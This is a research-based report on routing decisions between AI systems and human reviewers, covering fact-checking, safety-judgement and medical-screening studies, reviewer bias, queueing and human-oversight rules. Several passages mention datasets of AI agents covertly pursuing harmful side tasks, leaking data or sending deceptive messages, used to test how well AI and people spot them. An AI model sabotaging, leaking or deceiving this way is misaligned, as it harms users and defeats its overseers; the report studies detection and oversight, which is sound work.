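If the fact-checking company tests a router on 1,000 sentences, and its reviewers correct 40 errors but change 25 right answers to wrong ones, the gain over the AI system alone is 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 3.1 points, so the gain could be luck. With 4,000 sentences and the same rates, the interval narrows to 0.7 to 2.3 points. This comparison needs reviewers' verdicts only on the sentences that the router sends them. The company needs their verdicts on every sentence to find the accuracy of the reviewers alone or of the oracle.

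Three linked studies, all partly led by the researcher Rishub Jain, have compared routers with each side alone.

### A gain in fact-checking

The Google DeepMind fact-checking study found the largest gain from routing. In its first round, 475 people rated the 1,918 sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The router kept the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the raters' majority vote. Jain and colleagues report 89.3% accuracy for the router, compared with 87.7% for the AI fact-checker alone and 80.6% for the majority vote alone. An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still lower than the AI fact-checker's accuracy.

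The whole gain came from the 280 low-confidence sentences, on which the majority vote was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI. The vote produced about 30 more correct verdicts and required roughly 1,540 ratings. At the raters' speed, each additional correct verdict took about two hours of work.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which they acknowledge as a key limitation. This probably inflated the result only a little, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. In a later round, people rated all the sentences again, and the router reached 90.3% with the same threshold. The new ratings confirm the human raters' contribution to the result, but the sentences and the AI's confidence scores were the same, so it remains unclear how well the threshold would work on new sentences.

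### Almost no gain on a wider mix of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether routing also helps outside fact-checking. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required searching the web, reading a long text or knowing graduate-level science. Others involved judging from a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and 420 people recruited online gave three to five answers per question.

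The routing tests excluded one source because the AI was already right on 98.3% of its questions. The routers' thresholds were set on 40% of the remaining questions, and the routers were tested on the other 952. On those 952, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, the reviewers' majority vote 49.9%, and the best routers 69.3%.

That gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions. For one of the two best routers, three of the four were web-search questions and one was a science question. On the other six sources, that router scored the same as the AI alone.

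The study was too small to show whether such a gain is real. Xu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,500 questions to detect a gain like the one in fact-checking. They estimate that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive. A much larger gain is unlikely, though, because the routers handed over at most about 7% of the questions.

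People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so an oracle router, which always picks the correct answer when either has it, would have reached about 78% accuracy. The real routers achieved less than a twentieth of that possible 8.9-point gain over the AI alone.

### Safety judgements

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both the AI system and human reviewers make mistakes. They rejected tasks on which a test model was right at least 70% of the time and those without reliable answers. This left 3,957 questions from eight datasets. In one dataset, the judge decides whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it. In others, the judge decides whether an AI system's message is deceptive, or which of two replies a user preferred. 416 people gave 35,613 judgements, and the majority answer of three people counted as the human answer.

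People and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 were almost equally accurate, answering 62.5% and 65.3% of the questions correctly. Only people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so an oracle router, which always chooses a correct answer when either side has one, would have reached 78.0%.

Pairing either model with people also offered more potential gain than pairing it with the other model. The correlation between people and a model was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the questions held back for testing, an oracle choosing between a model and people would have reached 78.1% to 79.1%, while one choosing between the two models would have reached 74.9%. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

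Shi and colleagues tested routers on 260 combinations of a dataset, a confidence signal, a calibration method and a pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they counted only the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which overstates the routers' accuracy. Even so, the routers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the people or the model alone, whichever did better.

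Comparing a router with the better single source for each dataset is a strict test, because the better source can differ from one dataset to the next. On average, routing didn't help by that standard. Over all 3,163 test questions together, the best router between Sonnet and unassisted people reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone, a small but statistically significant gain.

### Why the gains shrank

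| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| People's majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Best router | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Oracle | not given | 77.8% | 79.1% |

In the study by Xu and colleagues, the accuracy gap between the AI and people was a large part of the problem. The AI was right and people were wrong on about 28% of the questions, more than three times the 8.9% on which people could correct it. A router that handed questions to people at random would have spoiled about three right answers for each error they corrected. To gain anything, the router had to find a small group of questions on which people would correct more answers than they spoiled.

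The gap doesn't explain the result for safety judgements, where people and Sonnet performed almost equally well. There, the routers couldn't predict which would be more reliable on a given case. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, as earlier sections described, and the level of agreement among the three raters was an even weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.64. In another test, Shi and colleagues trained one small model to predict whether an AI system's answers were right and another to predict whether people's were. The AUROC was 0.73 for the AI system and only 0.61 for people. A router needs both predictions, so even with a better confidence score for the AI system, it would still need a better way to predict when people are right.

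Whether people do better than the AI system when its confidence is low also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on questions about culture, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right 17 times and people 11. A router with one confidence threshold for both tasks would treat these questions alike.

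Some routers sent all or almost all questions to one side. One used a formula that combined Gemini's confidence with the raters' confidence. It sent every test question to Gemini and missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected. Another sent 96% of the household-robot questions to people.

Giving the router a written description of which cases suit people didn't work either. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people did well at finding facts that took a single web search and at recognising social manipulation, while the AI was better at multi-step reasoning. Shi and colleagues put such patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose who should answer. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router was about one point less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It gained 4.6 points on detecting deceptive messages but lost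 6.9 on cultural knowledge. A company that takes its routing rules from someone else's study should therefore expect to retest them on its own cases.

All three studies used lay raters from the recruitment site Prolific. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the raters' majority vote was right on only 44.3% of the graduate-level science questions and 12.5% of the questions from a very hard academic exam. Specialists would probably have corrected more of the AI's errors. Raters also improved with experience in the fact-checking study, where their average individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. The company's ten reviewers do this work every day, so routing cases to them may offer more room for improvement than these studies found.

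The results also depend on the AI system used. Jain and colleagues built their fact-checker on Gemini 1.5 Pro and tested it on replies that Gemini had written in late 2023 and early 2024. A newer model would probably leave fewer errors for people to correct, and the study doesn't show whether people would still do better than the model on cases where its confidence is low.

### Confidently wrong answers

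A router that relies on confidence can't correct errors the AI system is confident about. This limited even the successful fact-checking router. The AI fact-checker made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The other 125, more than half, never reached a person. Sending all the high-confidence sentences to the raters as well wouldn't have helped, because the raters were less accurate than the AI on those sentences as a group.

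The problem was worse when the task was to detect deception. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating the AI's confidence on 306 conversations and agent records. Every one had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, and recalibrating the scores can't fix that. On one set of conversations, in which an AI tutor might be steering the user towards something unsafe, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (83.3% compared with 81.7%), but the routers that did best overall gained nothing there.

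Most of the confident errors came from SHADE-Arena, a set of records in which an AI agent may be pursuing a harmful side task. The AI was right on 59.4% of these records but remained highly confident. Some of the errors may be due to the labels, because Xu and colleagues counted a record as innocent if the agent had failed to complete the side task, even if it had tried. An AI system that confidently and correctly spotted a failed attempt at sabotage would therefore be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used the same set, found a record where "suspicious" was marked wrong even though the agent had leaked data just as the model described.

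On household-robot instructions that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Routing lost many of these corrections because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. One router compared Sonnet's consistency with the agreement among the raters and chose Sonnet's answer in a tie. Sonnet's unanimous wrong answers prevented 39 corrections on unsafe tasks, and Gemini's prevented 18.

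Changing the type of router recovered few of the lost corrections. On the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, the consistency router and both versions of the router with written instructions all missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available. On the other five datasets, the corrections that all three routers missed made up only 3% to 4% of those available.

A confidence score that doesn't depend on repeated answers may help somewhat. Shi and colleagues trained an estimator to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final answer was right. They tested it on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with the questions from Xu and colleagues. On SHADE-Arena, Qwen gave five identical answers to 62% of the questions. The estimator's AUROC there was 0.67, compared with 0.56 for consistency. The estimator did better than chance, but relying on it would still leave many confident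 errors unreviewed.

### When reviewers see the AI system's work

All three studies also tried to make reviewers more accurate by showing them some of the AI system's work. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on sentences where the fact-checker was less confident. The best kind showed the search results and quotations that the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. On the 280 sentences below the threshold, individual raters were right 73.3% of the time with this help and 67.3% without help (one figure's caption gives 69.3%). Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the same kind of help, and the router's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

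Practice probably explains part of that rise. The 89.3% came from the first round of raters, and the 91.3% came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. In the last round, raters with and without help worked at the same time. The router reached 90.5% with the evidence and 90.3% without it, and on the low-confidence sentences the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered their individual accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

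Whether help is useful to a router depends mainly on the cases the AI system gets wrong, because a reviewer can improve only on those. The table shows how help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Study | What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | The AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations | +17.4 | +5.3 |
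| Shi and colleagues | Sonnet's three likeliest answers, with explanations | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | Subtasks, many with Gemini's answers filled in | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The first two rows cover individual raters on low-confidence cases, and neither gain on the AI's errors was statistically significant. The last two rows cover majority votes on all cases. In every row, help had a better effect when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

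In the study by Shi and colleagues, help barely changed overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's three answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But people who saw the three answers corrected 20.6% of Sonnet's errors instead of 36.7%, so the share of all questions on which a router could gain by choosing the person over Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

Listing alternatives didn't protect against this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters rarely picked the right one. On the deceptive-message dataset they did so in only 11% of such cases, even though the answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores. In one example, an AI assistant made a statement that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the second message as deceptive,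 but two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions chose its top answer, that the message wasn't deceptive.

Dividing a task into subtasks can also leave the original question unaddressed. When Xu and colleagues tried it, the final answers were wrong on all 17 deception cases in the test. The AI had divided up the subject of each conversation, such as gardening, and never checked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

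Shi and colleagues didn't establish that they had assigned people to the conditions in these comparisons at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The AI systems that helped people also couldn't search the web, though the models under test could on two of the datasets. This may explain much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on web-search questions when people saw Sonnet's answers. Even so, a company that tests help for its reviewers should measure both the reviewers' overall accuracy and how many of the AI system's errors they correct.

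### Evidence from breast screening

The evidence that an AI score can direct human effort is stronger in medicine, though the trials there were designed to answer a different question. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described an early medical router, CoDoC, in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It decides when to rely on a diagnostic AI system and when to defer to a clinician, the same choice the fact-checking company faces.

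The largest test is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the AI system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

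According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the group with standard double reading, and the radiologists' reading work fell by 44.2%. The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, followed 105,915 women for two years.

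| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance, although the headline on Lund University's page reads "Fewer missed cancer cases". The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method was not more than 20% worse, and it did. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant and came mostly from the additional cancers found at screening.

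MASAI is far stronger than the other studies in some respects. It assigned women at random, the readings determined their care, and the outcomes include cancers that appeared later. But a radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI system never handled a case alone. Without a group read by AI alone, the trial doesn't compare routing with the better of AI alone and radiologists alone. It also can't separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of the marks on the images. The routing score measured the risk of cancer rather than the chance that the AI system was wrong, which is sensible when a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary second reading.

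ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by the review, did measure AI alone. An AI system plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and the AI system alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. However, the AI system replaced a radiologist on every mammogram, so the trial didn't test routing by case.

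AI systems also give confidently wrong answers in screening, but radiologists make many of the same errors. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* calculated that if radiologists hadn't read the mammograms with AI scores of 1 to 5 in a sample of past screenings, they would have read 54% fewer mammograms and missed 15 of the 949 cancers they had found at screening. Another 74 women with low scores developed interval cancers, about a quarter of all the interval cancers in the sample. Radiologists had already missed those, so sending the mammograms to them would not have helped.

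### What a worker-task matrix might have added

None of these studies tests a worker-task matrix with an AI row, but the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for each dataset allow a rough calculation. Treating each dataset as a task type gives a matrix with eight columns, a row for each model and a row for the people's majority vote. The router then gives each dataset to whichever side, AI or human, was more accurate on it.

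| | People and Sonnet | People and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| People alone | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Best confidence-based router, unassisted people | 68.0% | 65.7% |
| Better side for each dataset | 68.1% | 67.1% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 78.1% |

By this calculation, the simple matrix would have matched the best confidence-based router with Sonnet and beaten it by over a point with Gemini. The comparison favours the matrix because it uses the test results to choose between the AI and the reviewers. A company would have to base that choice on earlier gold cases and would sometimes choose wrongly. Still, most of the gain with Sonnet comes from the 511 household-robot questions, where people were ahead by 6.4 points. Gold cases would probably have revealed a difference that large.

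Much of the gain disappears if the company can use both models. Choosing the better model for each dataset would have reached about 68.6% without any people. Adding people to the matrix would have raised this to 68.8%, a gain of about seven questions in 3,163. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the same method would have sent people only the AI-tutor conversations and gained one question in 952.

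Narrower task types might do better. In the cultural-knowledge dataset, each question lists four possible answers, and the judge marks each one true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one answer true, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. A router that sent only the first type to people would get 73 more questions right than Sonnet alone, a larger gain over Sonnet than any router in the table achieved. But 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true answer, so telling Sonnet this might correct many of the same errors without a reviewer.

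## Preparing reviewers for the cases a router sends them

Most of the studies of routing in fact-checking and safety judgements calculated a router's accuracy from ratings that people had already given. This assumes that people would judge the same cases equally well with a router at work. That may not hold, because a router gives reviewers a harder mix of cases, and they may know that the AI system has passed those cases on. Cases can also pile up faster than reviewers can read them, and reviewers get less practice on the routine cases that the AI system keeps.

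### Harder cases and more real problems

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. On the photographs used to design the router, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI system 97.2%. The router sent people about 1% of the photographs, those with AI scores in a range where people tended to do better. When 198 people recruited online judged 80 of these photographs with no message about the AI system, they were right 58.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

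The router didn't cause the whole drop. The online recruits were different people from the volunteers, and the researchers picked the 80 photographs so that the AI system was right on exactly half. But even on the photographs that the AI system had classified correctly, people who didn't see its answer were right only 66.3% of the time. An organisation that relied on the 96.1% figure for these photographs would have overestimated people's accuracy by about 30 percentage points or more.

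A router also changes how many of a reviewer's cases contain a real problem. Suppose a reviewer at the fact-checking company flags 80% of false sentences and 10% of true ones. The table compares a random mix of sentences with a mix that a router selected.

| Share of sentences that are false | Reviewer's accuracy | Sentences flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (random mix) | 88.8% | 18.4% | 52% |
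| 40% (router's selection) | 86.0% | 38.0% | 84% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows but flags twice as many sentences in the second. In practice, the reviewer's habits may shift too. A reviewer used to flagging one sentence in five may flag too few when the router sends many false ones, and one who expects every routed sentence to be faulty may flag too many. In visual search tasks, people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Bondi and colleagues' experiment can't show such a shift because the share of photographs containing an animal stayed at half throughout.

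The company should therefore measure the share of false sentences and the share of true sentences that each reviewer flags, using sentences the router has recently selected. With 100 such sentences, 40 of them false, the first share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

### Telling reviewers that the AI system deferred

Bondi and colleagues also varied what people knew about the AI system. Each person judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions, in which the screen showed no message, a message that the AI system had deferred, the AI system's answer, or both the message and the answer. People first practised on ten examples, including one that the AI system got wrong. They didn't know that the AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs.

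The table shows how often people were right. The figures in the right-hand column follow from averages that the researchers report.

| | AI answer hidden | AI answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| **No mention of deferral** | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| **Told that the AI system deferred** | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI system had deferred but not what it would have answered. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder once they knew a photograph was difficult, though they didn't measure how long people took. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the deferral message. If the 3.5-point gain carried over to the company's 1,500 daily reviews, about 50 more verdicts a day would be correct.

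Showing the AI system's answer hurt because people relied on it when it was wrong, as they did in the routing studies. Showing only the answer lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs that the AI system misclassified and raised it by only 5.1 points on those it classified correctly. People already tended to agree with the AI system when it was right, so showing them a correct answer could help less.

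A deferral message can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Such a patient may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none, and each condition has its own treatment. An AI system scored each condition separately.

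Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI system's scores. For the other 134, the software hid the scores that were likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you". It hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones. A real router could not pick out the wrong predictions so reliably. The table covers only the treatment decisions for which the software hid a score or would have hidden it.

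| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI system defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI system deferred.

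The clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it as a sign that the patient did not have it. Another possible explanation is that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Practice with such tools may therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

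In one experiment, each photograph needed one answer, and the AI system deferred on the whole photograph. In the other, each patient needed three answers, and the AI system could give two and defer on the third. This difference probably matters. The fact-checking company asks for one verdict per sentence, so its work is closer to the photographs. If it split a sentence into a name, a date and a figure, and showed AI verdicts on two of them, reviewers might neglect the third. In 100 routed sentences of which 40 are false, an 11-percentage-point rise in the miss rate would let through about four more false sentences, each costing 200 dollars. The company should test its message on its own reviewers and count misses separately from false alarms.

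### When cases arrive faster than reviewers can read them

Congestion is the build-up of waiting cases when a router sends more cases than reviewers can handle. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases a day. If the router sends 90 every day, nothing is left over. If it sends 110, ten cases are left over each day, so after ten days the backlog is 100 cases and a new case waits a full day. A queue can form even when the average daily load is below capacity. A router that alternates between 130 cases and 50 also sends 90 a day on average, but leaves 30 waiting after every busy day.

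With a backlog of 100 cases, the company can accept the delay, ask reviewers to hurry, or lower the confidence threshold below which the AI system hands a case to a reviewer. Suppose reviewers are right on 85% of these cases and the AI system on 75%, and that hurrying lowers the reviewers' accuracy to 80%. The table shows the results ten days later.

| Choice | Right answers per 110 cases | Backlog on day 20 |
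|---|---|---|
| Delay: keep sending 110 a day | 93.5 | 200 |
| Haste: review 110 a day | 88.0 | 100 |
| Lower threshold: send 90 a day | 91.5 | 0 |

Delay gives the most right answers, but each answer takes longer to arrive than the last. Haste gives more right answers than lowering the threshold only if reviewers' accuracy stays above about 83%. Lowering the threshold gives two fewer right answers a day than delay, and the difference is smaller if the router keeps back the cases on which a reviewer would help least. Once the backlog is gone, the router can send 100 cases a day.

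Delay is most harmful when a wrong decision does damage while the case waits. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a website where a harmful post stays visible until a reviewer removes it. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

In their model, posts come in types. The AI system knows how harmful posts of type $k$ tend to be, but only a reviewer can see how harmful a particular post is. Write $r_k$ for the expected loss per period if the AI system makes the better of its two choices, keeping or removing the post. Write $\ell_k$ for the number of periods during which people would view the post, and $Q_k$ for the number of posts of that type already waiting. The router sends a post for review when

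$$\beta\,r_k\,\ell_k\geq Q_k,$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily errors count against delay. The left side is the loss that a review could prevent, and the right side stands for the delay that one more post would cause. If the left side is 12 for some type, the router sends such posts as long as no more than 12 are waiting.

In this model, a fixed threshold on a post's average harm ignores how much posts of the same type vary. A type that is harmless on average may include some very harmful posts that only a reviewer would catch. The threshold also stays the same when posts surge or reviewers go home. Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 periods, with nine reviewers for the first four-fifths of each cycle and two for the last fifth. Their rule's average loss stayed close to that of an ideal benchmark. Rules that ignored the actual queue did much worse, including one that adjusted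 to the expected numbers of posts and reviewers.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to language models. The model's confidence is again the share of repeated answers that agree, here out of 20. The system either gives the answer or puts the question in a queue for an expert. If $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $b$ is the number of questions waiting, the best rule is to defer when the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

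$$\tau(b)=1-\frac{M(b)}{c_e},$$

where $M(b)$ is the price of the expert's review plus all the future cost of making the queue one question longer. The threshold also depends slightly on how much time is left.

The experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 to each round a question waits. The experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the system should send a question to an expert when its own answer is less than 75% likely to be correct. Even when the queue is empty, a new question waits about 1.9 rounds on average, which lowers this threshold to at most 69%. A question that joins four others waits about 13 rounds, for a penalty of 0.40, which lowers the threshold to at most 35%. With a queue that long, the system should answer many questions that it would send to an expert if the queue were empty.

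Saketos and colleagues tested their learning rule on two sets of maths questions and one set of medical exam questions, using small Qwen models. Accounting for the queue made a large difference when the experts were slow and none when they could answer every question before the next one arrived. The quality of the confidence score also mattered. On the medical questions, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers to a question agreed. In that setting, a rule that treated the agreement score as accurate fell short of the best possible rule by 20 to 65 times as much as the best learning rule did.

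A router that learns during use gets feedback on whether the AI system was right only for the cases it sends to reviewers, and only after those cases have waited for review. In another of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, under one rule, reviewers always worked on the longest queue. They never read posts of a type that was harmful 95% of the time, because the queue for another type was always longer, so the AI system never learned that those posts were harmful. Lykouris and Weng's remedy reserves one place at the front of the queue for a post from a type that the AI system still has little information about.

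In both models, reviewers are always right, so the models don't show what happens when reviewers rush. The fact-checking company can still use the main idea by adding the cost of waiting to the review cost $c$ in its rule $L(h-q)>c$. At the company's prices, a delay that costs 14 dollars would raise the required gap in accuracy from 3 percentage points to 10.

### Whether reviewers lose skill

The best-known evidence that working with AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such a system and the three months after. The study measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can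 become cancer. They did so in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the decline. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

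| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, but a moderate loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

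Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some colonoscopies when their performance without it was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to a company with a router, because its reviewers keep working alongside the AI system, as the Polish doctors did.

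In both studies the AI system assisted doctors rather than taking cases from them, so neither tests what happens when reviewers no longer see routine cases. As a precaution, the company could give each reviewer ten routine sentences a day, which would take about 24 minutes. The reviewers would then spend 100 reviews a day on routine sentences instead of low-confidence ones, where those reviews would produce about nine more correct verdicts than the AI fact-checker alone. Whether ten sentences a day are enough to preserve skill is unknown.

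### What counts as human oversight

If the AI system handles 8,500 of the company's 10,000 daily sentences, no person reads most of its output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. Checking a chatbot's sentences would probably not count as high-risk in itself.

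The duty doesn't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as these, which the Act lists in an annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) examined the Act and 36 other UK and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. Article 14 covers overseers' ability to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, avoid relying on it too readily, and override it or intervene. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers training, authority and support. These provisions leave organisations important choices about how review works and don't set a share of cases that a person must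 read.

Yorke's experiment shows how much an AI system's set-up can affect the share of cases sent to reviewers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight set-ups that differed in details such as the instructions, the examples and the answer format. Their accuracy, judged against human coders, was almost the same, at 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same routing rule to all eight, flagging any output that scored below 0.99 for human review. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

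| | Default set-up | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on outputs not flagged | 83.6% | 68.7% |

By these figures, the default set-up would have sent a reviewer about 65% of the labels that disagreed with the human coders, while step-by-step reasoning would have sent about 2%. An organisation using either set-up could truthfully say that a person reviews every uncertain output.

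The way Yorke extracted the scores may explain much of the difference. When the model reasoned before answering, the score could come from a word that preceded the final label, so it may not have measured confidence in that label. No reviewers took part, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors they would have corrected. But an organisation could make the same mistake with its scores without noticing, because accuracy would look normal.

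Yorke found that the UK and EU documents call for testing and human oversight but don't consistently cover how cases reach reviewers. One UK testing framework recommends testing the triggers that hand a case to a person and the means of overriding the system. The fact-checking company could run such a test by mixing sentences it knows are false into its normal work. Suppose the AI system wrongly approved 50 of them. If 20 of those reached reviewers, who flagged 15, human review would have caught 15 of the 50 errors, or 30%.

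## Keeping accuracy estimates current as models, inputs and reviewers change

A worker-task matrix shows how accurate people and AI systems were when the company last tested them. Jung and Lease treated each worker's accuracy as fixed and left open what a router should do when workers tire or gain practice. Such changes over time are called drift. A reviewer's accuracy can drift within a day, an AI system's can change overnight, and both can change when the kinds of cases change.

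### Reviewers who tire or learn

Two workers with the same record can have very different chances of getting the next case right. *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have each got five of ten cases right. Alice alternates between right and wrong answers. Bob got the first four wrong and the last four right, so he is probably more likely to get the next one right than his 50% average suggests.

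Their model gives each worker a hidden score $x_t$ that changes from case to case:

$$x_t=c+\varphi x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad P(\text{right at }t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_t}}.$$

The constant $\varphi$ sets how much of the previous score carries over, $c$ pushes the score up or down, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. A positive $\varphi$ produces streaks like Bob's, and a negative one produces alternation like Alice's. Ignoring the noise, if Bob has $c=0.1$, $\varphi=0.9$ and a starting score of −1, his chance of being right rises from 27% to 31%, 35% and 39% over the next three cases and eventually levels off at 73%.

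The test data came from crowd workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. For all but seven workers, the model was better than the worker's accuracy so far at predicting whether the next answer would be right, on a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. (The paper gives the total number of workers as 63 in one place and 73 in another.) But the model requires a record of whether each past answer was right, and a company that had this for every case wouldn't need reviewers.

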